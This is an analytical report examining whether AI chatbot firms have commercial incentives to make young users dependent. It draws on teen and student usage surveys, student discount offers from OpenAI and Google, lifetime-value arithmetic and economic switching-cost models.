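# Commercial incentives for AI firms to make young users dependent

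## What dependence means and how chatbot firms earn money

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose assistants that people use to write, study, search and plan. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion apps, marketed as a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. Both kinds have become a common part of young people's lives within about four years, and several of the firms that make assistants try to attract students with free or discounted plans. Parents, teachers and legislators have begun to ask whether chatbot firms profit from making young users unable or unwilling to stop. Answering that requires knowing how much a user who stays is worth to a firm, how much the firm would spend to keep one, and which of several quite different things "dependence"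 refers to.

### Young users: minors and students

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. For schoolwork, 54% had used chatbots, and one in ten did all or most of their work with a chatbot's help. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. It found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had already used a chatbot, although the most popular ones set a minimum age of 13.

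AI use is higher still among students, at least for coursework. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) found that 57% of American college students use AI weekly for coursework, and about one in five use it daily. In Britain, Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 94% of full-time undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier.

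Young people use chatbots heavily, but so do adults in their thirties and forties. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) gives a daily rate of 31% for adults aged 18 to 29 and 34% for those aged 30 to 49, much the same as for teenagers. School sets young users apart, as does the number of years they might remain customers.

"Young users" also covers two groups that need to be considered separately. The generous price offers go mostly to students aged 18 and over, while the worry about emotional attachment mostly concerns minors. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the two and claim that a cheap student plan leads a 14-year-old to fall in love with a chatbot.

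The line between the two is blurry for emotional uses, though. In Stephenson and Armstrong's sample, 15% of undergraduates used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness; in Pew's, 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a far higher figure from a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them either for company or in moments of stress, loneliness, anxiety or overload. That category is broad, and would presumably include a 17-year-old NPR interviewed who uses a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative study body, reports documented emotional harms among adults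 as well as minors. It treats the distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots as of little use for policy, since people seek company from both.

### Four kinds of dependence

A user is dependent on a product when giving it up would be hard or painful. Dependence is broader than addiction, a clinical concept that is difficult to apply to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, and that critics find too little evidence of real impairment to justify the term. Stopping can be hard for at least four reasons.

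One form of dependence is habit, in which past use makes present use more likely or more valued. A student with this habit opens the app when starting work, without considering whether the task calls for it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 described themselves as dependent. Those 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. This kind of habit consists of returning often, so a firm or regulator that looked only for very long sessions would miss it.

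Reliance means needing the tool for a task that one could otherwise do, or could have learned to do, as when a student can no longer draft an essay alone. One of Milton's respondents, a programmer, had noticed coding skills "begin to atrophy" as reviewing the chatbot's code took the place of writing it. Nobody tested the respondents' skills, so this is evidence of what users feel. Common Sense Media's March survey has a rough measure for children. Among those who use AI for homework, 16% have trouble starting or finishing it without AI, and among daily homework users the figure is 28%. The same survey found that children who struggle to stay focused on assignments turn to AI more often, so some of the 28% would have had trouble anyway.

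Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot that feels like a relationship. A teenager who grieves when a company deletes a character is attached to it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as likely to come from teenagers, and found guilt, obligation and grief even in users who knew the companion was artificial. Because they had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their study describes what attachment is like but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The bond can be strong among people who already use Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a finding that active users expect to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

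The last kind comes from switching costs, which are what a user loses in money, time, data or comfort by moving to a rival. A student may stay with an assistant they don't particularly like because it holds two years of notes and a rival would have none. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving becomes psychologically as well as practically harder once the stored material includes intimate disclosures. The argument is theoretical and not backed by measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

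These kinds of dependence can occur separately. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 of the posts. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency (the model had become part of the user's work), 27% expressed attachment, and 6.3% expressed both. Roughly four in five of the posts that expressed either one expressed only one. The posts came from just 381 accounts, all belonging to people motivated enough to post, so the shares are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users at large.

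### Dependence on a firm, dependence on chatbots, and satisfaction

Exactly what the user cannot give up matters a good deal to the firm. The student who cannot draft an essay alone can get the draft from ChatGPT, Gemini or any other assistant. This category dependence enlarges the market for all firms without tying the student to one of them. The two years of notes create firm-specific dependence, and a beloved character usually does too, although Lai mentions earlier research in which some users tried to rebuild a lost companion on another service. Habit can create either kind, because the reflex may be to open one particular app or to ask any chatbot.

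Most survey evidence is about dependence on AI in general rather than on a particular product. When Common Sense Media asked how hard a month without AI would be, 20% of young AI users and 42% of daily users answered that it would be somewhat or very hard. A teenager who dreads a month without AI might still readily swap one product for another. Many already multi-home, meaning they use several rival products at once. NPR spoke to a 15-year-old who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini and has lately come to prefer Gemini. *A survey of 1,458 US teens*, an item in the newsletter Ben's Bites, lists Pew's figures by product: 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 9% Character.AI. Those shares add up to 125%, and only 64% use any chatbot at all, which works out at about two products per user. Some of that use will be teenagers just trying a product out. *Platform Choice,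 Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) therefore counts only tasks that people actually send to more than one assistant, and asks whether everyone else sticks to one product because it suits them best or because they are locked in.

A firm's retention figures (the share of users who stay in a given period) cannot distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones. A satisfied user stays because the product is better than the alternatives and would willingly leave for a better one, while a dependent user would find leaving hard even then. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a separate survey, reports that 47% of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". Only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live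 without. One reading is that AI is like a word processor, which people use without loving it. Another is that teenagers are ambivalent about their own use.

One source of such ambivalence is what economists call present bias, which means giving the present so much weight that one later regrets one's choices. On Sunday a student resolves to write Thursday's essay unaided. On Thursday the effort is immediate and the benefit of practice is far off, so the student has the chatbot write it. A naive student expects to keep the resolution next week and takes no precautions, whereas one who foresaw the lapse might delete the app or work in the library without a laptop. One of Milton's respondents was present-biased but not naive, knowing that the chatbot's answers would "not help me further down the road" but using it anyway "to just get it over with". Naivety matters more to a seller, because naive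 users do not take future dependence into account when they accept a cheap offer today.

### What a user who stays is worth

Chatbot firms can earn money in four ways. A subscription is a flat fee, usually monthly, for a stronger model or higher limits. With advertising, third parties pay for the user's attention. Under payment by use, which software developers are more familiar with than teenagers are, the customer buys a quantity of computing or text. In-app purchases are single payments for extras, and suit companion apps. *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, an essay by the educator and AI developer McLean that is openly critical of the industry, describes how companion apps offer a free version with message limits, delays and lapses of memory, which grow more irritating as the user becomes more involved, and sell a subscription that removes them ($9.99 at Character.AI).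 Chatbot firms must also pay for inference, the computing needed to produce each reply, which is a minimal cost for most online services. A heavy user on a flat fee can cost the firm more than the fee brings in.

Lifetime value is the discounted profit that a firm expects from a user over the whole time the user stays. Let *m* be the yearly margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the user), *r* the yearly retention, that is, the chance that a user stays for another year, and *d* the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The first year brings *m*. The second brings *m* only if the user is still there, and a year late, so it counts as *mrd*; the third counts as *m*(*rd*)², and so on. The series sums to

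lifetime value = *m* / (1 − *rd*).

If a user brings in a margin of $60 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the user is worth 60 / 0.46, or about $130, at a retention rate of 0.6. At a retention rate of 0.8, the user is worth 60 / 0.28, or about $214. The firm would therefore pay up to $84 per user for anything that raised retention from 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't include the reason a user stays, so this increase is worth $84 whether it comes from a better product or from stronger dependence.

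The sum also shows why a below-cost offer can be rational. If a firm spends $150 on free service to win each paying student, it loses about $20 per student at the lower retention rate and gains about $64 at the higher rate. Youth by itself adds little, because few users are left after ten years. Even at a retention of 0.8, less than 4% of the $214 comes from the years after the tenth. Those years matter only when retention is very high. At 0.95, they make up about a fifth of a value of $414. If the margin is negative, as with a free user who sees no advertisements and never pays, higher retention increases the loss.

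### The argument in five premises

The case for suspecting an incentive to make young users dependent runs as follows.

1. Firms win young users below cost.
2. They recover the loss only from users who stay.
3. Dependence makes users stay.
4. Design can increase dependence.
5. The gain exceeds the added costs in computing, departures, reputation and law.

If all five premises hold, a firm that cares about profit has a reason to design for dependence. The third, fourth and fifth would create some incentive without the first two wherever the margin is positive, even if every student paid full price. The first two strengthen that incentive, since a firm that starts with a $150 loss needs its users to stay. The second fails if someone else, such as a university or an advertiser, covers the cost from the start. The third requires dependence on the firm's own product, since a student who just needs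 some chatbot can switch to a competitor. In the fifth, "departures" are the users whom pushy or cloying design drives away. This premise is probably the hardest to settle from outside, because the firms hold the figures.

The conclusion concerns firms' incentive to make young users dependent. Firms may not act on it, because a stronger incentive or moral scruples can outweigh it. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. The company says this version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). If the restriction works, OpenAI gives up some of the attachment users would otherwise form. A firm that doesn't intend to make users dependent may still do so simply because its product is useful.

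Harm also needs its own evidence, since many people rely on calculators without being harmed. In the JED Foundation's survey, young people who turned to AI when distressed reported poorer mental health. But Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across whole populations, though it still favours legislation.

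## Free and discounted plans for students: three explanations

The first two premises are that firms win young users at a loss and that they recover the loss only from users who stay. Student offers are a good place to check both, because firms publish the terms, but not their costs. An offer's length and its rules on eligibility and cancellation give some indication of what the firm hopes to gain.

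### What the firms have offered

Three AI firms courted American college students within about two weeks in April 2025. Anthropic was first, with Claude for Education, a version of its assistant for universities that has a mode for guiding students by asking questions. VentureBeat reported that Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College would provide it across their campuses. A day later OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month subscription, was free for college students in the United States and Canada. Students, including existing subscribers, could claim two free months between 31 March and 31 May, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus is free for a short time* (2025). Marketing Magazine's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free to Students in Exam-Season Blitz* reports that OpenAI's Kate Rouch called the promotion, which included billboards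 and podcasts, "our first scaled marketing campaign".

Google's offer was much longer. In *College students in the U.S. are now eligible*, Woodward (2025) announced that American students who signed up by the end of June 2025 would get Google's premium AI plan free until their exams in spring 2026. TechSpot gives the end date as June 2026, so a student who signed up on the first day would get about 14 months free. Later in 2025, Google (2025) promised a free year to students around the world.

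Google and OpenAI both made new student offers for the academic year that began in autumn 2026. Google offered American students a free year of Google AI Pro, and students in more than 140 other markets a free year of the cheaper AI Plus (Shen 2026, *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us*). Those markets include India (Google, *Start the academic year with one year of Gemini, on us*) and 27 African countries (Okosi 2026, *One year of Gemini, on us for students*). Google also sells students a bundle of AI Pro and YouTube Premium for $8.99 a month in the United States (MacRumors 2026, *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro*). OpenAI doubled its free period for students to four months but left out Canada, according to its *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*. In India, OpenAI had already given all users a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, which is now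 running out for the first people who signed up (Business Today 2026, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*).

| Offer | Who can or could claim it | Opening price | Price afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, spring 2025 | College students in the US and Canada | Free for 2 months | $20 a month | Android Authority |
| Google One AI Premium, April 2025 | College students in the US | Free for up to 14 months | About $20 a month | TechSpot |
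| ChatGPT Go, India, from November 2025 | Anyone | Free for 12 months | ₹399 a month | Business Today |
| Google AI Pro, August 2026 | College students in the US | Free for 12 months | $19.99 a month | Shen |
| Google AI Plus, August 2026 | College students in over 140 other markets | Free for 12 months | $4.99 a month or local equivalent | Shen |
| Google AI Pro with YouTube Premium, 2026 | College students in the US | $8.99 a month for up to 4 years | Standard price | MacRumors |
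| ChatGPT Plus, autumn 2026 | College students in the US | Free for 4 months | $20 a month | OpenAI |

Google (2026) requires students on its free plans to be at least 18 and to use a personal account, and it excludes supervised accounts, which parents manage for children. OpenAI's offer depends on college enrolment.

Some students get a chatbot through their university instead. OpenAI's *Issue 5* (2026), a newsletter for educators, shows that the company aims its free months at students whose campus does not provide ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities. In schools, OpenAI has started by offering ChatGPT to staff. ChatGPT for Teachers is free until June 2028, according to OpenAI, and is not open to pupils.

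Other offers reward use or recruitment. OpenAI's *Codex credits for Students* describes a $100 credit, valid for one year, for its programming tool Codex. Students who use up the credit can buy more. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, gave students one free month in 2025 and let them extend it to up to 24 months by referring other students. Terms vary considerably between firms, so conclusions about OpenAI and Google may not hold for Microsoft or xAI.

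### What each explanation predicts

Price discrimination means charging groups different prices because they are willing or able to pay different amounts. Cinemas do it with student tickets. The discount brings in people who would not have paid the full price, and the cinema still earns something on each seat. If AI firms are doing the same, we would expect the student price to be low but still cover the cost of serving the student. We would also expect the discount to last as long as the person is a student, and the firm to check that they still are.

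A free trial addresses a different problem, which is that people cannot judge some products until they have used them. The firm earns its money from those who try the product and like it. A trial offered for this reason should be short and available only once per person. A student can learn in an afternoon that a chatbot can help with an essay, but might need a few weeks of coursework to decide whether the paid version is worth $20 a month more than the free one.

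If the discount is an investment in loyalty, the firm accepts a loss now because it expects the student to stay and pay later. The well-developed economic theory of switching costs predicts that such an offer will run below cost, last long enough for habits to form, renew automatically and come with storage or other products that the student would miss. But loyalty does not have to mean dependence. A firm might lose money on students for a year simply because it is confident that they will like the product and go on liking it.

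Some features of the offers fit all three explanations, so they do not help to choose between them. Any firm that offers students a special price needs to exclude non-students, whatever its reason for the price. Automatic renewal is nearly as uninformative, because ordinary subscriptions and short trials also renew automatically.

### How the offers compare

A price of zero is hard to explain as price discrimination. Each reply costs the firm money to compute, so the firm serves a student who pays nothing at a loss unless someone else pays. The loss may be small, because many of these students would otherwise use the free version, which also costs money to run, and some will claim the plan and hardly open it. Even a small loss satisfies the first premise for the free months.

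Google's bundle with YouTube Premium looks much more like a student ticket. Students pay $8.99 a month, a 70% discount that can last for four years. In its student discount terms, Google (2026) requires students to prove their status every year and says it may move them to the standard price when they stop studying. It is unclear whether the first premise applies to the bundle, because it is not known whether $8.99 covers the cost of both products.

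OpenAI's two free months in spring 2025, timed for final exams, could be explained as a generous free trial. Google's 14 months are too long for that, because nobody needs more than a year to find out whether a chatbot is useful. The eligibility rules for the 2026 offers also fit the trial explanation badly. Google says British students whose free year from 2025 has expired can have another. OpenAI accepts students who used an earlier promotion, and even those who already pay for Plus. Paying subscribers don't need a trial, and OpenAI gives up $80 for each one who claims four free months. It may simply want to avoid annoying existing customers, who could otherwise cancel and sign up again with a new account.

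The second free year in Britain also fits poorly with the simplest version of the loyalty explanation, in which Google waits for the habit to form and then starts to charge. Google may be willing to wait until the students have salaries. Or it may have found that too few would pay after the first year, which would mean that a year of free use had not made most of them dependent enough to buy the plan. Google has at least cut the cost of the offer by replacing AI Pro, the British plan of 2025, with AI Plus.

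The two firms' cancellation terms differ in a way that matters to students who know they are forgetful. Both firms require a payment card at the start and charge it when the free period ends, so such a student might want to cancel on the first day and keep the free months. A student who does this under OpenAI's terms loses every month after the current one. Under Google's terms, the membership may remain active until the free year is over. Google also promises a reminder within a month of the end, which it would have little reason to send if it were counting on students to forget.

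Storage is the clearest source of switching costs in any of these offers. The American plan comes with five terabytes. A student who uses more than the free allowance and then cancels must delete files or buy a membership before storing anything new. Engadget's *Google is offering college students a year of its AI Pro plan* pointed out this problem when the offer appeared. But this would tie the student to Google's storage, not necessarily to Gemini. Google also sold storage under the Google One name for years before it added AI to the plans, so it may not have created the bundle to trap students.

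A smaller promotion in Britain encourages students to put their coursework into Gemini. The first 10,000 who activate the free plan and create a study notebook get a voucher for a small Domino's pizza. A study notebook holds a student's lecture notes and other course materials, which Gemini uses to build quizzes and a study plan. The voucher therefore rewards students for a step that makes leaving Gemini a little harder. It is also an ordinary way to get people to try a new feature, and the promotion costs Google little.

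Google's free year fits the loyalty explanation best. OpenAI's four-month offer is harder to classify because it covers about one semester and is open to people who don't need a trial.

OpenAI's offers to people who are not students make it less likely that youth is the main reason for free plans. OpenAI says American service members and people who left the military within the past year can get ChatGPT Plus free for a year, three times as long as students can. Its free year in India was open to everyone. Both offers fit a more general aim of gaining users quickly. Google has the same aim. TechSpot linked its 2025 student offer to a target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of that year, and The Next Web's *Google is giving college students a free year of AI Pro* describes the 2026 offer as widely seen the same way.

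### Whether firms recover the cost from users who stay

The best evidence for the second premise would be the share of students who pay after the free period ends and how long they keep paying. OpenAI's and Google's pages about the offers don't give these figures, and no outside estimate has turned up. Google's first American offer ended in June 2026, so Google presumably has the figures for that group.

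A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a student costs $5 a month to serve and, after the free period, would pay $20, leaving the firm $15 a month. If 95% of paying users stay from each month to the next, the average one stays for 20 months and brings in $300. A free year costs the firm $60 per student, so one student in five has to become a paying user for the firm to break even. Four free months cost only $20, and one in fifteen is enough. If monthly retention rises to 97.5%, the average stay doubles to 40 months and the firm needs only half as many students to convert. The longer the free period, then, the more the firm needs either a high rate of conversion or long stays. (Students who would have paid anyway don't count towards the total, because the firm gained nothing by giving them free months.)

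The $5 monthly cost is only an assumption, but if it also holds outside the United States, Google would never recover what it spends on students in countries where its plan renews at $4.99. Google must be able to serve these students for much less, or expect them to move to a more expensive plan, or want something other than their fees.

Firms could also have other reasons to offer student plans. VentureBeat suggests that data from students helps firms improve their models, which would repay part of the cost even if the students left. It also expects graduates to recommend the tools they know to their employers, whose contracts are worth far more than a student subscription. The firm would benefit this way only if graduates still preferred its product, but they would never have to pay for a personal plan. With a campus licence, the firm doesn't have to rely on students paying later, because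 the university pays from the start.

OpenAI appears willing to give up some revenue to keep users. When some Indian subscribers to ChatGPT Go tried to cancel in August 2026, OpenAI reportedly offered them three months at ₹99 a month, about a quarter of the normal price. Kanchwala writes in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that the offer may appear after a user has complained about the price in a survey and named Gemini as the alternative. Telephone and newspaper companies also offer discounts when customers threaten to leave. However, users who need a discount to stay are not very dependent on ChatGPT.

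### Google's documents about schools

The terms of an offer are only indirect evidence of what a firm wants from it. Court filings from January 2026 contain some of Google's own reasoning, although about different products. School districts, families and state attorneys general had sued Google, Meta, ByteDance and Snap, accusing them of building addictive products that harmed young people's mental health. The heavily redacted filings included a Google presentation from November 2020. According to Roth's report for The Verge, *Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests*, the presentation stated that bringing children into Google's ecosystem "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime". It included a study of how the laptop brands used in schools influence later purchases, and suggested that YouTube in schools could create a "pipeline of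 future users".

People who start young on a company's operating system give it their loyalty "early, and potentially for life", according to a line that appears several times in the slides. The line seems to be a quotation from a 2017 New York Times story about Google's success in schools. Google's staff evidently found the idea worth repeating, but that is weaker evidence than if they had written it themselves. They were less confident in other slides, noting that schools often blocked YouTube and that efforts to make it safe for schools had "yet to work".

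A Google spokesperson, Jack Malon, told The Verge that the documents "mischaracterize" the company's work. He said that YouTube does not market directly to schools, that Google was responding to demand from teachers, and that administrators control how pupils use the platform. Google could be responding to teachers and also hoping to gain lifelong customers, so his reply doesn't really rebut the sentence about loyalty.

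These documents apply only partly to Gemini. Google wrote the presentation, which was about laptops and YouTube, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A pupil may also use a school Chromebook every day for years without having chosen it, whereas a student with a free Gemini plan can open ChatGPT in another tab. But the reasoning about loyalty applies to any product people first use when young. Google itself linked Gemini to Chromebooks in 2025, when its announcement of the free plan for British students, *Bringing the best of AI to university students, free of charge*, mentioned Chromebooks for every classroom as part of the same mission. In *The higher‑ed AI gambit*, analysts at the research firm EMARKETER went further, arguing that AI firms were copying the Chromebook strategy. That is the analysts' inference, and the documents are not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic intends.

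Since November 2026 Google has tied its school business more closely to its AI. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports Google's announcement that pupils using its classroom software would lose access to its search engine unless their school system also accepted its AI. On 1 December parents from eight states sued to have Gemini removed from Google's education products. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) that Google entered schools to turn pupils into lifelong customers. No court has ruled on this. Google answers that it builds its classroom tools to support learning, not to "maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools control access. Los Angeles has switched off Google's AI summaries on pupils' devices. The search rule shows that Google is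 using its position in schools to spread its AI among minors, whom the free student plans do not reach, but not whether Google expects those pupils to stay loyal after they leave school.

### Why the young in particular

The extra years that a young user has ahead add little to lifetime value, even when retention is very high. For a user with *n* years ahead, the formula becomes

lifetime value = *m* × (1 − (*rd*)ⁿ) / (1 − *rd*).

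With a yearly margin *m* of $60, yearly retention *r* of 0.97 and a discount factor *d* of 0.95, a 20-year-old with 60 years ahead is worth about $759 to the firm, and a 55-year-old with 25 years ahead about $665. The younger user is worth only about 14% more, even with the very generous assumption of 97% retention. At 80% retention, the difference is about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the margin stays the same, which is questionable for students, whose incomes usually rise. If the margin grew by 5% every year, the younger user would be worth about 53% more. But that growth would have to continue for the whole 60 years, taking the margin from $60 to more than $1,000. A jump in income soon after graduation is more plausible, and it matters more to the firm because it comes early. This gives the firm a reason to win students shortly before they start to earn, regardless of how long they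 live afterwards.

A stronger reason is that fewer young people have settled on a rival. Someone with years of work in another assistant needs a large discount to move, while a free month offered at the start of term may be enough for a first-year student. A new group of these students arrives every autumn. This advantage may be shrinking. Nearly all the British undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey already used AI for assessed work, and many presumably had a favourite before university. If so, a firm that wants to be first has to reach people while they are still at school, and OpenAI now has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

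Young people may also form habits more easily or keep them longer. If so, a free year does more to keep a customer at age 20 than at 45, and the firm benefits well before the distant years that add little to lifetime value.

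## Switching costs: low prices first, higher prices later

The third premise is that dependence makes users stay. Economists have studied one form of dependence, switching costs, since the 1980s. In their standard model, customers who would lose something by leaving stay and pay more than newcomers, which supports the premise. But the model also weakens the case against cheap student offers. If firms compete hard enough for new customers, the early discount makes up for everything those customers later overpay.

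### The two-period model

Paul Klemperer developed several versions of the model, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) presents the simplest one. Two identical firms sell a service in two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to its second-period price. A customer who changes firms between the periods bears a switching cost.

Suppose the first period is a student's last year at college and the second is their first year in a job. Serving a user costs either firm $10 a month. Moving to the other firm would cost the user $72 in effort and lost material, or $6 a month over the second year.

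In the second year, the lowest price the rival can offer is $10 a month, because it has no later profits from which to recover a loss. Accepting that offer would cost the user $16 a month, including $6 for switching. The current firm can therefore charge $16 (or a cent less), keep the user, and earn $6 a month above its costs.

In the first year, both firms know that whichever wins the student will earn that $6 later, which is worth $5.40 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Each firm is willing to lose up to $5.40 a month to win the student, so they undercut each other until the price falls to $10 − $5.40 = $4.60.

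Some students will stop using chatbots when their coursework ends. Let *c* be the monthly cost, *s* the switching cost, *d* the discount factor and *r* the chance that the student stays. Then

first price = *c* − *rds*, and later price = *c* + *s*.

If only 70% stay, the first price rises to 10 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 6 = $6.22. At a price of zero, the firm loses the full $10 a month, which it recovers only if the later markup is about $15.87, since 0.7 × 0.9 × 15.87 = 10. A plan that renews at $20 has a markup of only $10 at this cost, so one paid year would not cover the loss from a free year.

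If everyone stays, the student pays $4.60 in the first year and $16 in the second, which is worth 0.9 × 16 = $14.40 today, for a total of $19. Without switching costs, the student would pay $10 in each year, and the total would also be 10 + 9 = $19. The totals match because the firms compete in the first year for both years of the student's business, so the student gets the later markup back in advance, as a first-year discount. This happens even if the student doesn't know the price will rise, because the firms know and set their first-year prices accordingly.

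When some students leave, the result holds only on average. At 70% retention, a student who stays pays $20.62 in present value, which is $1.62 more than without switching costs. A student who quits after the first year pays $3.78 less than without them, so the students who depend on the product subsidise those who lose interest.

### When the early discount does not make up for the later price

The first condition is strong competition for newcomers. If no rival bids for the student, the firm can charge $10 in the first year and $16 in the second, and the student pays $24.40 in present value. Competition may also fail to push the first price below zero. If leaving would make a student lose $20 a month instead of $6, firms would compete the first price down to minus $8 if they could. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices attract customers who leave as soon as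 the offer ends, and paying people to use a chatbot would do the same. If the firms stop at zero and later charge $30, a student who stays pays $27 in present value instead of $19. The firms may spend the difference on advertising, which doesn't benefit the student.

When users find it hard to leave, a firm can also exploit them by letting quality fall. This matters for chatbots because a free version can get more advertisements or tighter limits without a price increase.

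Failing to foresee a price increase does not harm naive users in the simple model, but misjudging their own behaviour does. *Procrastination Markets* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2024) models naive, present-biased customers who keep putting off the effort of switching.

Suppose a student could save $6 a month for the next year by moving to a cheaper rival, but the move takes an afternoon that the student values at $30. Present bias halves the weight the student gives to everything in the future. Never switching would cost $72, which feels like $36, so switching today for $30 seems better. Switching next month seems better still, because the effort feels like $15 and the extra month at the higher price feels like $3, a total of $18. The student waits, makes the same comparison a month later, and ends up paying $72 more over the year.

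More opportunities to switch can make this worse. If the student could switch only twice a year, waiting would mean six more months at the higher price. The delay would feel like a $33 loss, so the student would switch today. Heidhues and colleagues describe a competition paradox in which more firms or more marketing can raise prices, because better offers arrive more often and customers find it easier to wait for the next one. Chatbot subscribers can switch on any day, so they never face a deadline.

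The early discount also fails, because people who expect to switch soon do not much care which firm they start with, and a firm gains little by offering them a better deal. In one version of the model, two firms offer short free periods and then charge the highest price that customers would pay. Customers plan to use one free period and then the other, but never get round to the second. Making a free period longer would not attract anyone, because customers expect to use both anyway.

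This does not describe Google's free year for students very well, since Google presumably made the offer that long to attract users. The evidence that Heidhues and colleagues cite comes from markets such as energy, insurance and credit cards, where trying a rival takes some effort, whereas trying another chatbot takes a minute. Procrastination is more likely to affect students who mean to cancel a plan when the free months end, or who have a lot of material to move.

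The calculation also leaves out any harm from dependence itself. If a student loses the ability to write an essay unaided, neither price reflects that loss, and a cheap first year does not make up for it. Competition may add to the harm, because the more a firm expects to earn from dependent users later, the lower it will set its first price and the more students will sign up.

### Do switching costs raise prices?

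Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs usually raise prices overall. Firms often have to charge old and new customers the same price, so a firm with many customers who are unlikely to leave gains more from a high price than from a lower one that would attract new customers. Its rivals can then charge more too.

Other economists think that two-period models give the wrong impression because they end just after the price increase. In *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, an unfinished draft, Cabral (2008) models two firms that compete for each customer over an endless series of sales. The customer's current firm can charge somewhat more than it otherwise would, and the other firm must charge somewhat less to make up for the cost of switching. If the switching cost is small, these two effects roughly cancel out in the average price, but the average still falls because both firms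 also cut prices to gain the advantage in the next sale. If the switching cost is large, the current firm makes most of the sales at its higher price, so the average can rise.

Arie and Grieco (2014) argue in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* that even a firm that cares only about this month's profit may cut its price if most of the customers it could win currently buy from other firms, because it has to compensate them for the trouble of switching. This applies mainly to firms with a smaller than average market share, so it would fit Anthropic's Claude better than ChatGPT. Pearcy (2016), in *Bargains Followed by Bargains*, finds that switching costs make a market more competitive when it has enough firms and less competitive when it has few.

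The evidence from other markets is mixed. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, cited by Arie and Grieco, estimate that the median shopper's switching cost is about 12% of the price for margarine and 21% for orange juice. Cabral reports their claim that switching costs of this size lower prices. But Viard found that prices fell when American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers after changing provider, which suggests that the difficulty of switching had kept prices high. Park found that the same reform for mobile phones lowered prices for heavy users but not for light ones. The grocery and telephone results may differ simply because the switching costs differ in size, since a business that has advertised its number for years has far more to lose than someone trying a new orange juice.

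Even a large switching cost may be worth less to a firm than it appears. In the two-year example, the rival had no future profits to bid for in the second year. If the market continues, the rival will again offer $4.60 to anyone who moves, and the current firm can charge only $10.60 without losing the user. That extra 60 cents a month, received forever, is worth $72 today, which equals the user's switching cost. *The Value of Switching Costs* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos, 2010) states that "one can only pocket the switching cost once," in a model that assumes new competitors keep arriving. Student offers play a similar role in the chatbot market, since they are open to people who already use a rival.

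The firm earns more when its users' switching costs differ. Suppose that half of them have a switching cost of $72 and the other half have none, so that the average is $36. The firm's profit is then about $65 per user under Biglaiser and colleagues' formula. It is expensive for a rival to compete for the users who find it hard to move, because a price cut that attracts them will also attract the others, who will leave again for the next bargain.

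### What a user loses by leaving a chatbot

Some switching costs, such as the time it takes to learn a new product, exist whatever the firm does, but firms create others on purpose. The standard example is the frequent-flyer programme, which gives travellers a reason to stay with one airline even when switching would otherwise cost them nothing.

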